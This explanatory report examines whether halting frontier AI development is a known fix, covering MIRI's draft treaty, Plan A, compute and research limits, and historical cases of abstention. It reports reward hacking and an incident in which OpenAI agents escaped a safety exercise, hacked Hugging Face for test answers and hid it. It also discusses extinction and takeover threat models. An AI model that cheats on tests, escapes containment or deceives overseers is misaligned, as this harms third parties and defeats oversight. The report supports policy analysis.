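# Is halting frontier AI development a known fix that leaves only a coordination problem?

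## Frontier AI, its risks and the proposals to halt it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, and the work of making more capable ones. In 2026 these systems are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code, and the agents that companies build from them to do long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Many of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners think superintelligence could kill everyone, and have proposed slowing frontier AI development, pausing it or banning it permanently.

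### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a huge mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The developer starts with random weights and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, a program, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Thousands of specialised chips do this together for weeks or months. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning because all of these help it predict text.

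After this large training run, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings of the model's own answers, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant or an agent. The finished weights are a file, which the company copies onto many chips to run the model for its customers. The same chips can be used for training and for running models, but a developer that stopped training could keep selling the models it already had.

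Compute is the computing power that goes into both. Engineers measure the total used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a halt, has drafted a treaty on superintelligence. According to its *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps half that in practice, so one chip would need more than 600 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks, and sixteen would need about 40 years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in the full text of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of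 Artificial Superintelligence*, that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Frontier training needs a great deal of expensive equipment, so plans to restrain AI tend to start with the chips. But developers keep finding better methods, and this algorithmic progress lets them reach the same capability with less compute. As a result, a training run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year.

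### Alignment and superintelligence

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is hard because of how developers make models. Training finds weights that score well, and nobody can write a goal directly into a trillion weights. Researchers can sometimes identify features in the weights associated with particular inputs or outputs, but as Scher and colleagues point out, no one can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever a program passes its tests. The agent may learn to fix programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they see it in current models.

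People can usually notice when today's models go wrong and retrain them. The worry is that they couldn't do this with a superintelligence. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off and it controls more resources, and one that outplans and outwits people could secure both. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to human extinction. The AI might act against humans deliberately, for instance to keep them from building a rival to it, or humans might die as a side effect of its pursuing a goal that didn't include their survival. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people have never managed to make a perfectly trustworthy human either, but that humans are about equal in power, so a group can restrain one of its members. He argued that this wouldn't work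 against something far more intelligent than all of them.

Each step here is open to argument, and informed people give very different estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Yampolskiy has put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. Even the lowest of these figures would be an intolerable risk in a nuclear power station, for example.

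As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI systems have improved quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, described a further acceleration since the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next AI. That month OpenAI released a model named Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI at about human level in all areas, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Alignment has lagged behind. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of the closed environment of a safety exercise and hacked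 another company, Hugging Face, to look for answers to the test they were taking. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions. Amodei, whose own company has had milder incidents, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. Heads of AI companies have reasons to talk up their products, though Amodei was using this forecast to argue for slower development.

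### How the idea of stopping took hold

For years, people who feared extinction from AI mostly worked on alignment rather than on slowing AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that slowing down deserved much more thought than it had received, though it did not claim to know that doing so was right. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had heard many reasons for not trying, including that slowing the careful developers would give reckless ones the lead, that worldwide agreement seemed out of reach, and that campaigning against AI companies would alienate friends inside them. Grace saw a double standard, because the same people who gave up on coordination as too ambitious had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. Grace also argued that restraint is not unusual, since the world already holds back from valuable things such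 as human cloning and many kinds of medical research.

A few months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories continued training. Amodei still thinks the request made little sense at the time, because there was no good answer to what anyone would do with the extra months. Models were then too weak to deceive or scheme much, so there was little to study. The objection has merit, because the value of a fixed-length pause depends on what people learn or arrange during it.

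The institute's next big statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition had no fixed length and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed. One signatory, writing in Stuff, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, thought "ban" was the wrong word and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, in comments collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Both descriptions fit the text, but neither settles how long scientists would take to agree, or whether they ever would.

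The Hugging Face incident drew more powerful people into the discussion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the industry might have to pace itself, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

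### A halt, a slowdown and a permanent ban

People use "pause", "ban" and "slowdown" loosely, but the differences matter in this report. A halt stops all work that raises frontier AI capability, by every actor able to do it, whether or not an end is planned. A permanent ban is a halt with no intended end. In a slowdown, capability keeps rising at a deliberately reduced rate.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed proposal for a halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the scale of AI training, restricts research that would get around those limits, and monitors its members. People could keep using existing AI. The halt is meant to be temporary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, defines a halt as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence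 that it can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think reaching that confidence could take decades.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a slowdown but says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would spend longer on each model's alignment and safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm the work. The plan starts with evaluators inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and then whatever agreement governments can reach with authoritarian states. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 1 December 2026) reported that Amodei had proposed legislation to slow development, and that AI safety experts thought it would still permit dangerous progress.

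The leading example of a ban with no planned end is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or company could develop or deploy superintelligence, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The summary gives no condition for lifting this ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI in general, but only until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly, to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. If Brockman is right about Astra, a court might find that the ban covers a product already on the market.

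Others want a ban without the bill's complications. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, as does Yampolskiy. He would keep narrow systems, such as AI for curing a particular disease, but never build a general superintelligence.

### Plan A

One well-known proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it in July 2026 as a sequel to its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Axios reported in *First look* that they are asking for a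 "verified slowdown".

*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario that starts in the late 2020s, with AI speeding out of control and an American president offering China joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The two governments declare their computing infrastructure, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move existing chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. All new training runs stop while they negotiate. Training then resumes under Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though the weights stay secret.

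In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, lays out the rest of the timetable. In the early 2030s the two countries continue development under a ceiling on capability, which they raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the most gifted humans. The models stay in heavily guarded data centres, where vast numbers of them work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them some last-resort powers, including control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander admits that this last step comes so quickly for the sake of the story. He would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said that a safe superintelligence would take that long.

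Plan A is therefore a slowdown with two stops in it, though Alexander expects the economy to grow at double-digit and even triple-digit rates along the way. The authors considered a much longer stop, which they call Plan S. They think it might well work better if the deal were stable, but they expect that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. This is why they want to get alignment done quickly, while the agreement lasts.

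### What a halt leaves to be discovered

The proposed delays range from a year or two (Amodei) through roughly a decade (Plan A) and possibly decades (MIRI) to a permanent halt (Yampolskiy). They largely reflect how hard each author thinks alignment is. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models and that a little more time would help greatly. MIRI thinks the field is far from ready. Yampolskiy thinks nobody will ever control a superintelligence, so no amount of waiting would help.

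It is hard to say what kind of problem a halt is supposed to solve, because proposals differ on whether anything would remain to be discovered once everyone stopped. MIRI calls the race to superintelligence a coordination problem, meaning that every party would gain if all acted a certain way, but none can bring that about alone. On that description, the remedy is known and the remaining work is diplomatic. Yet MIRI also says that its agreement would allow time for urgently needed research into how to design superhuman minds safely, and Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. Yampolskiy would need no such research, only a prohibition that holds for as long as there are people able to break it.

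## The argument that not building is already a complete solution

Yampolskiy's position rests on a simple thought. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody is in danger from one yet, and if nobody ever builds one, nobody ever will be. Some people conclude that the world already has a complete solution to the risk and lacks only the will to use it. Written out, the argument runs like this:

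1. The danger comes only from AI systems that people choose to build.
2. Refraining from building them takes no technique that anyone has yet to discover.
3. People therefore already know of a fix.
4. All that remains is to get everyone to refrain, which is a coordination problem.

Few people, if any, defend all four lines without qualification. Those who come closest usually add a condition or two, and most of the difficulty is in those conditions.

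### Who argues this, and how much they claim

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, probably comes closest to making this argument. In *AI is not inevitable*, he announces a new organisation, Evitable, to campaign against the race to superintelligence, and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. "I think the barriers here are political, not technical," he writes. He says he doesn't know whether this is the best plan, but he hasn't heard a better one. In another post, *Stop AI Now*, he writes that "there are still a lot of details to be worked out" about how to stop AI, and he doubts that anyone will really know how until the major powers make it a priority.

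Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made a more guarded case to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 November 2025. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2025), he called the risk from very advanced systems "a very challenging coordination problem", because one developer that slows down does little to stop another from building the same thing. He said the world could keep its chatbots, self-driving cars and drug discovery tools, and had to stop only the race to AIs that exceed humans in every way. When a member asked about the "off-switch" in MIRI's publications, Bourgon explained that it meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict frontier AI, including the ability to verify and enforce an agreement. "We're not there yet," he said. Part of what he calls a coordination problem is therefore building things that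 don't exist. The prohibition he wants would also be temporary, as in MIRI's draft agreement, so his fix still requires a discovery before the ban can end.

Katja Grace asks questions instead of making the claim outright. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who are supposedly trapped in the race, all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She asks what exactly would stop them if they talked and decided they all wanted to pause. They are rich, clever and well connected, and presumably one of them could reach the leader of China. "Do you think they couldn't figure out the verification and policing details?" These are good questions, and people who call coordination impossible seldom answer them in detail. But the last one assumes that a few capable people could settle verification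 if they tried. If it needed years of engineering, the four could agree completely and still have no way to trust one another.

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe concludes after a 12-week course on AI safety that not building AGI is an "obvious (though not easy) solution". (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, Sharpe means a system that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains, acts on its own for more than a month at a time, and runs faster and more cheaply than people do.) On this view, the real alignment problem is whether humanity can coordinate to stop. Yet Sharpe, writing in 2025, thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted, and preferred to get agreement in advance on the warning signs that would trigger one. Sharpe jokingly leaves line four, making sure that no critical mass of developers goes ahead regardless, "as an exercise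 for the reader".

### One developer and every developer

The claim that the danger comes only from what people build looks almost true by definition. MIRI's *The Problem* warns that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", so the warning doesn't apply if they don't build it.

The word "choose" is the weak point in this argument, because developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Krueger compares the situation to a train heading for a cliff that nobody can see through the fog, an image he takes partly from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A company might set out to train a somewhat better coding agent and get something much more dangerous. To be safe, developers would have to stop well short of the danger and give up some systems that would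 have been harmless. They would also have to agree on what to give up. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who testified beside Bourgon, admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence and questioned whether a moratorium on something undefined was the right course.

The word "people" is also a weak point in the claim, because AI now does much of the work of building the next AI. If a system escaped its developer and trained a successor, no person would have chosen to build that successor. The breakout of OpenAI's agents in July makes this easier to imagine than it was a few years ago. The claim is safest if the halt starts before any AI can escape and train a successor.

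The claim that refraining takes no new technique has a different weakness, which is that "refraining" can mean one developer stopping or all of them stopping. The claim is plainly true for one developer, since Amodei could cancel a training run without any new scientific discovery. Whether it is true for all developers depends on how they come to refrain. A government may be willing to stop only if it can see that its rival has stopped. If nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden training run, somebody has to invent one, so solving the coordination problem includes solving an engineering problem.

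David Manheim makes a similar point in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, a reply to Krueger. He argues that research supplies the measurements, definitions and tools, regulation makes companies use them, and treaties give countries a reason not to defect. If he is right, calling something a coordination problem doesn't settle whether the knowledge to solve it exists. That depends on what the parties would need to know about each other, and on whether inspectors with today's equipment could find it out.

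### Hardin's technical solution

Halting frontier AI development is not a technical solution under the best-known definition of the term, although people sometimes describe it as a solved technical problem that only needs politicians to act. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) defines a technical solution as one that requires "a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, was building on an article about the nuclear arms race by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had observed that each side kept gaining military power and losing security. They concluded that science and technology alone could offer no way out and would probably make matters worse.

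Hardin uses the example of tick-tack-toe, where no way of playing will beat an opponent who understands the game. A determined player can hit the opponent over the head, falsify the records, or refuse to play. Refusing, which Hardin notes is what most adults do, may be very sensible, but it isn't a technique for winning.

A halt is a refusal to play, and it requires companies and governments to give up something they want. Alignment, if it worked, would be much closer to a technical solution, because a discovery would make AI safe while companies went on competing and governments went on wanting the most powerful AI. Supporters of a halt would do better to say that it requires no knowledge that nobody has yet. That is separate from Hardin's question of whether a remedy would change people's techniques or their conduct, because a remedy that changes their conduct may or may not require such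 knowledge.

Hardin's own main example shows how the two can mix. He thought that population growth had no technical solution and wanted coercive limits on births. Since 1968, the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen by more than half, in most countries without such coercion. People came to want fewer children, but contraceptives also made it much easier to have the number they wanted.

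Hardin imagines a pasture open to all that fails even though every herdsman knows fewer cattle would save it. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain, which Hardin calls +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, which he calls −1. With ten herdsmen, the owner of each extra animal gains about 1 and loses about 0.1. So he adds it, the others reason the same way, and the pasture is ruined. The parallel with AI is loose, since a developer would suffer the whole of an extinction and not a tenth of it, which changes the incentives. But the example still shows that a group can fully understand the remedy and fail to use it.

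Hardin also did not expect appeals to conscience to help. In the case of population, he argued, people who heed the appeal have fewer children than people who ignore it, so each generation contains fewer conscientious people. Something similar could happen among AI companies. A company that stops frontier development loses revenue, staff and influence, and leaves the work to companies with fewer scruples. For pollution, Hardin recommended laws or taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to clean its waste than to dump it. He also wrote that prohibition is "easy to legislate (though not necessarily to enforce)".

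### Avoiding, handling and solving

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, has a more exact vocabulary for what a halt would achieve. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, begins with two goals. The first, Safety, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that act against the intentions of their designers and users end up as the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. The other goal is Benefits, meaning access to the main good things that superintelligence could do for people, such as curing diseases. Anyone who fails on Safety has failed on the alignment problem. Carlsmith separates three ways of not failing:

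- **Avoiding** the problem means not building superintelligent AI agents at all.
- **Handling** it means building them and keeping control, without becoming able to draw safely on their main beneficial capabilities. The developers might dare to use them only for mathematics, for instance, or only in an extremely restrictive environment.
- **Solving** it means building them, keeping control, and becoming able to put those capabilities to work safely, with both Safety and Benefits achieved.

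Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and Safety with Benefits "victory". Avoiding the problem usually suggests costly non-failure, but people might still get most of the benefits from narrow systems, from large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat better than humans, or from enhanced human minds. Carlsmith is mainly looking for paths to victory, but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

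In these terms, a halt avoids the alignment problem. So does the present situation, since no one has yet built a superintelligent agent, and hardly anyone finds that reassuring. The value of avoiding the problem depends on how long the avoidance lasts. In the earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith points out that a world which avoids the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually handle the problem or fail to. A permanent ban would prevent them from being built, but any temporary halt, including the one Scher and colleagues propose, eventually leads to handling the problem or failing to.

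A temporary halt leaves the alignment problem unsolved, but solving alignment may also leave a coordination problem, so it would be unfair to demand permanence only of a halt. One developer could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while a rogue AI built by a less careful company was already loose. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a 2024 essay in Time, gives three reasons why alignment was a problematic solution from the start, one of which is that a friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. The others are that alignment research has moved more slowly than AI itself, and that nobody has settled whose values a superintelligence should have.

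Solving the alignment problem and avoiding it leave people in different positions, however. People who had solved it would have safe superintelligent help with whatever came next, including making later systems safe and getting rival powers to cooperate. Carlsmith calls these "transition benefits" and cares about them most. People who had only avoided the problem would have more time and whatever AI they had kept. In a later essay, Carlsmith strongly supports being able to restrain AI development but, partly because of this difference, disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to drop technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively.

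### Is the argument trivial?

A sceptic might accept all of this and still call the argument empty. Ceasing to burn fossil fuels would end most of the human contribution to climate change, and nuclear disarmament would end the danger of nuclear war for as long as everyone stayed disarmed. Neither requires a scientific discovery, yet nobody thinks climate change or nuclear war is a solved problem. If a halt is a known fix only in this sense, the phrase may just make the fact that people could behave differently sound like a solution.

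There is a little more to the argument than that, because some dangers can't be fixed by abstaining. A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen passes from an animal to a person, or changes in a way that lets it spread. People can lower the odds by changing how they farm and trade animals, but no agreement to abstain from anything would bring the risk close to zero. They also need vaccines, drugs and ways of spotting outbreaks, some of them for pathogens that no one has seen. In 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of these two, AI is more like nuclear war, because abstaining would bring the risk close to zero.

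Krueger is right to emphasize that "build no superintelligence" is an instruction people could follow, even allowing for some uncertainty. "Build only aligned superintelligences" would also remove the danger if everyone obeyed it, but it is much harder to follow because developers don't yet know how to align a superintelligence and couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

The argument can't show that getting everyone to follow the instruction is any easier than finding the missing knowledge would be. A reader put a version of this objection to Krueger in the comments on *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*. In that post, Krueger set political obstacles aside to ask first what ought to happen, and argued that a halt would be easier to monitor and enforce than rules about how to develop or use AI. The reader answered that, with politics set aside, regulation should work just as well, because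 countries could simply comply with the rules, and people would also get the benefits of AI. The objection is that Krueger can't assume states would agree to a halt without letting others assume they would comply with regulation.

Krueger conceded that this was a good point. He replied that when people discuss what should happen, they imagine a magic wand and have to decide how powerful it is. He suggested that the wand should be able to get a policy adopted but not control how people behave afterwards. If they would have reasons to break the rules, the policy must deal with those reasons. Krueger said he hadn't fully thought this through, but it is the best answer to the charge of triviality. It separates a description of success, such as "everyone refrains", from a measure, such as a treaty with inspectors, penalties and a plan for dealing with cheats. One can ask whether such a treaty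 would work among people who were tempted to cheat.

Krueger thinks that a sufficiently thorough halt would work. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, he argues, a country that broke the agreement would probably need years to rebuild them, and the others could use that time to negotiate. But if the chips remained and only certain uses were permitted, a country could announce that it was leaving the agreement and resume development at once.

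### When abstaining has worked

The most successful case of abstention is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The chemicals drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The remedy was to stop making them. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, the world has phased out nearly all of the substances it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

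Abstaining from CFCs turned out to be cheap. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas cooled their food. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes instead. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. Substitutes for several uses weren't ready in 1987, but chemists had promising candidates, and the treaty's timetable gave manufacturers a reason to finish developing them. So the best example of a known fix needed some new knowledge, which the treaty helped to produce. Checking compliance was also manageable. When factories in eastern China illegally made large amounts of one CFC in the 2010s, scientists noticed from air samples that its concentration was falling more slowly than it should, and most of the production stopped soon after they published.

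Sharpe hopes that "tool AI" could be the substitute here, and borrows the physicist Anthony Aguirre's rule that AI systems should be autonomous, general or intelligent, perhaps even two of these, but never all three. Sharpe's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (intelligent), self-driving cars (intelligent and autonomous), and large language models (intelligent and general, but not capable of planning and acting on their own). The last example is out of date. Customers want all three qualities at once, so companies now sell language models as agents that work for hours without supervision. Narrow tools could still be very useful, especially in medicine and science. But unlike refrigerator buyers, who lost nothing when the gas changed, a company or an army that wants the most capable AI loses something if it has to accept a less capable one.

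Fossil fuels are a harder case because they supply about four fifths of the world's energy. If everyone stopped burning them tomorrow, most freight would stop, many homes would go cold, farmers would soon run short of fertiliser, and a great many people would die. Governments that are serious about climate change therefore try to make giving up fossil fuels affordable, rather than treating a sudden stop as the fix. They have had some success, since the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s. People knew decades ago that they should burn less coal, but engineers only later developed much of what makes that practical.

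Nuclear weapons have no such substitute. Engineers know how to dismantle a bomb, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990. But nine countries still have about 12,000 warheads, and any country that gave up its own would have to trust the others not to hide a few. They would also still know how to make more. Krueger finds some encouragement in the comparison, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and no country would have to hand one over. He asks how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been about to build the world's first nuclear weapon. He may well be right that the Americans would have stopped it, but the United States built the first one itself, largely out of fear that Germany would do so first.

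Sharpe collects several other cases of restraint and explains why they were easy. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned weapons that had no commercial value and were less effective than others armies had at the time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most nuclear testing in the atmosphere, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and the arms race went on. Countries that agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit could detect a violation fairly easily and were afraid of accidents. Most countries turned against human cloning, which revolted the public and would have taken decades to show results. These examples are good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can. But as Sharpe also says, they are weaker evidence that companies and governments would give up a technology in which they see trillions of dollars and a decisive military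 advantage.

### Four tests of a fix

The cases differ in ways that suggest what a halt would have to do to deserve the name of a fix.

To be a complete solution, a halt has to remove the risk. The nuclear test ban achieved one of its purposes, reducing radioactive fallout, but left the danger of nuclear war about the same. Similarly, a ban on very large training runs would achieve little if developers could reach the same capability with small ones.

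**People have to be able to carry out and check the fix by existing means.** The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly broke it by running a huge weapons programme, Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Sharpe expects AI to be harder to check than missile silos or atmospheric nuclear tests, since the same chips and algorithms serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

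**A halt has to last as long as the danger does.** Krueger objects that a pause by the United States alone would buy only a few months, or a few years with luck, before others caught up. A joint halt could last longer, but it would have to hold until someone met the condition for ending it, or indefinitely if it were permanent.

**It has to do more good than harm.** Stopping all use of fossil fuels overnight would pass the other tests for as long as it held, but it would be a terrible idea. The benefit of a halt is roughly the harm a catastrophe would do, multiplied by how much the halt reduces its probability. If the harm is extinction, a halt could be worth very large sacrifices, but not if it barely changed the odds.

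| People abstain from | Does it remove the risk? | Can they do it and check it now? | Does it last? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, over decades | Yes, partly by sampling the air | So far | Little, thanks to substitutes |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Most fallout, but not the arms race | Yes | So far, though France and China tested until the 1970s and 1980 | Little, since states could test underground |
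| Nuclear weapons | Yes, until someone rearms | They can dismantle bombs, but could miss a hidden stockpile | Doubtful, since the knowledge survives | The loss of deterrence |
| Fossil fuels | Most future warming | Yes | Only with good substitutes | Many lives, if sudden |
| Nothing that would prevent natural pandemics | No | – | – | – |

The argument for not building addresses the first of these tests, and only if every developer complies and stops in time. It assumes the second is met and omits the other two. These gaps don't make it wrong, and Carlsmith observes that some opponents of restraint are no more thorough. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the realistic scenarios where, as they admit, humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal.

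A halt that does better on one test may do worse on another. Krueger would dismantle the chips and the factories, which would make cheating slow and fairly easy to notice, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. MIRI would let people keep that AI, but the chips would then have to stay on, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether a data centre was answering customers' questions or training the next model.

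## What a halt would have to prohibit

A rule against building superintelligence would give engineers little idea which of their planned work was illegal. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, and by the time a system met it, a ban would come too late. So the draft bans activities that inspectors can recognise beforehand, mainly large training runs and research that makes training more effective. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

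### The limits on training and chips

The draft sets its main limits in FLOP for training runs and in H100s for clusters of chips.

| Activity | Does the draft allow it? |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | No, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training | No |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Yes, with inspectors' approval |
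| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Yes, without telling anyone |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only at a declared and monitored site |
| Running existing models | Yes |

A developer who wants to train in the monitored range must first hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, on the spot. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. If the model starts to show worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body can order a pause.

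The upper limit is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave room for algorithmic progress. One precedent they cite is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by displacement and made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships. The treaty also shows a risk of such limits, because naval designers responded by getting more fighting power out of every ton.

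The limit on chips supports the limit on training. By the draft's estimate, sixteen H100s running at reduced numerical precision would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. People with undeclared chips could therefore train small models, but training a prohibited one would take too long to be practical. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters and move them to monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

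In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change any of these thresholds for up to thirty days, but the United States and China could each veto the change.

### The limits on research

To keep developers from getting more out of each permitted run, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites to escape monitoring, and on designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would let some of this work continue under supervision and prohibit the rest. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited part. Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they see no other way to stop capability from rising.

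Researchers could continue working on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular jobs. The technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations from the training limits. This work would be allowed only if it didn't advance general cognitive capabilities. That is easy to judge for a program that reads X-rays but much harder for one that writes software, because a company that improves a coding agent is usually also improving its ability to reason and plan.

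If inspectors couldn't tell whether chips were running today's AI or training something new, the operator would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which governments might limit AI development, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. First, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. Next, the two governments exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance. The limits take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving alignment and related problems, and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely. The sketch has no dates, and development continues through the first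 three stages, so a limit that looked cautious in 2025 might look much less cautious by the time it took effect.

### Getting more from a finished model

Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute "will not pause AI development", even if it is lower than what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. MIRI's research ban is meant to deal with this. But developers can also make a finished model more capable, sometimes by methods that hardly look like research.

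Developers can train an existing model further on difficult problems. They can also write a program around it, called a scaffold, that calls the model many times, lets it use tools and keeps notes between calls. Or they can use more compute at run time, such as by having the model attempt a problem a hundred times and choose the best answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that such improvements add a threefold gain in efficiency each year, on top of the gains from better training.

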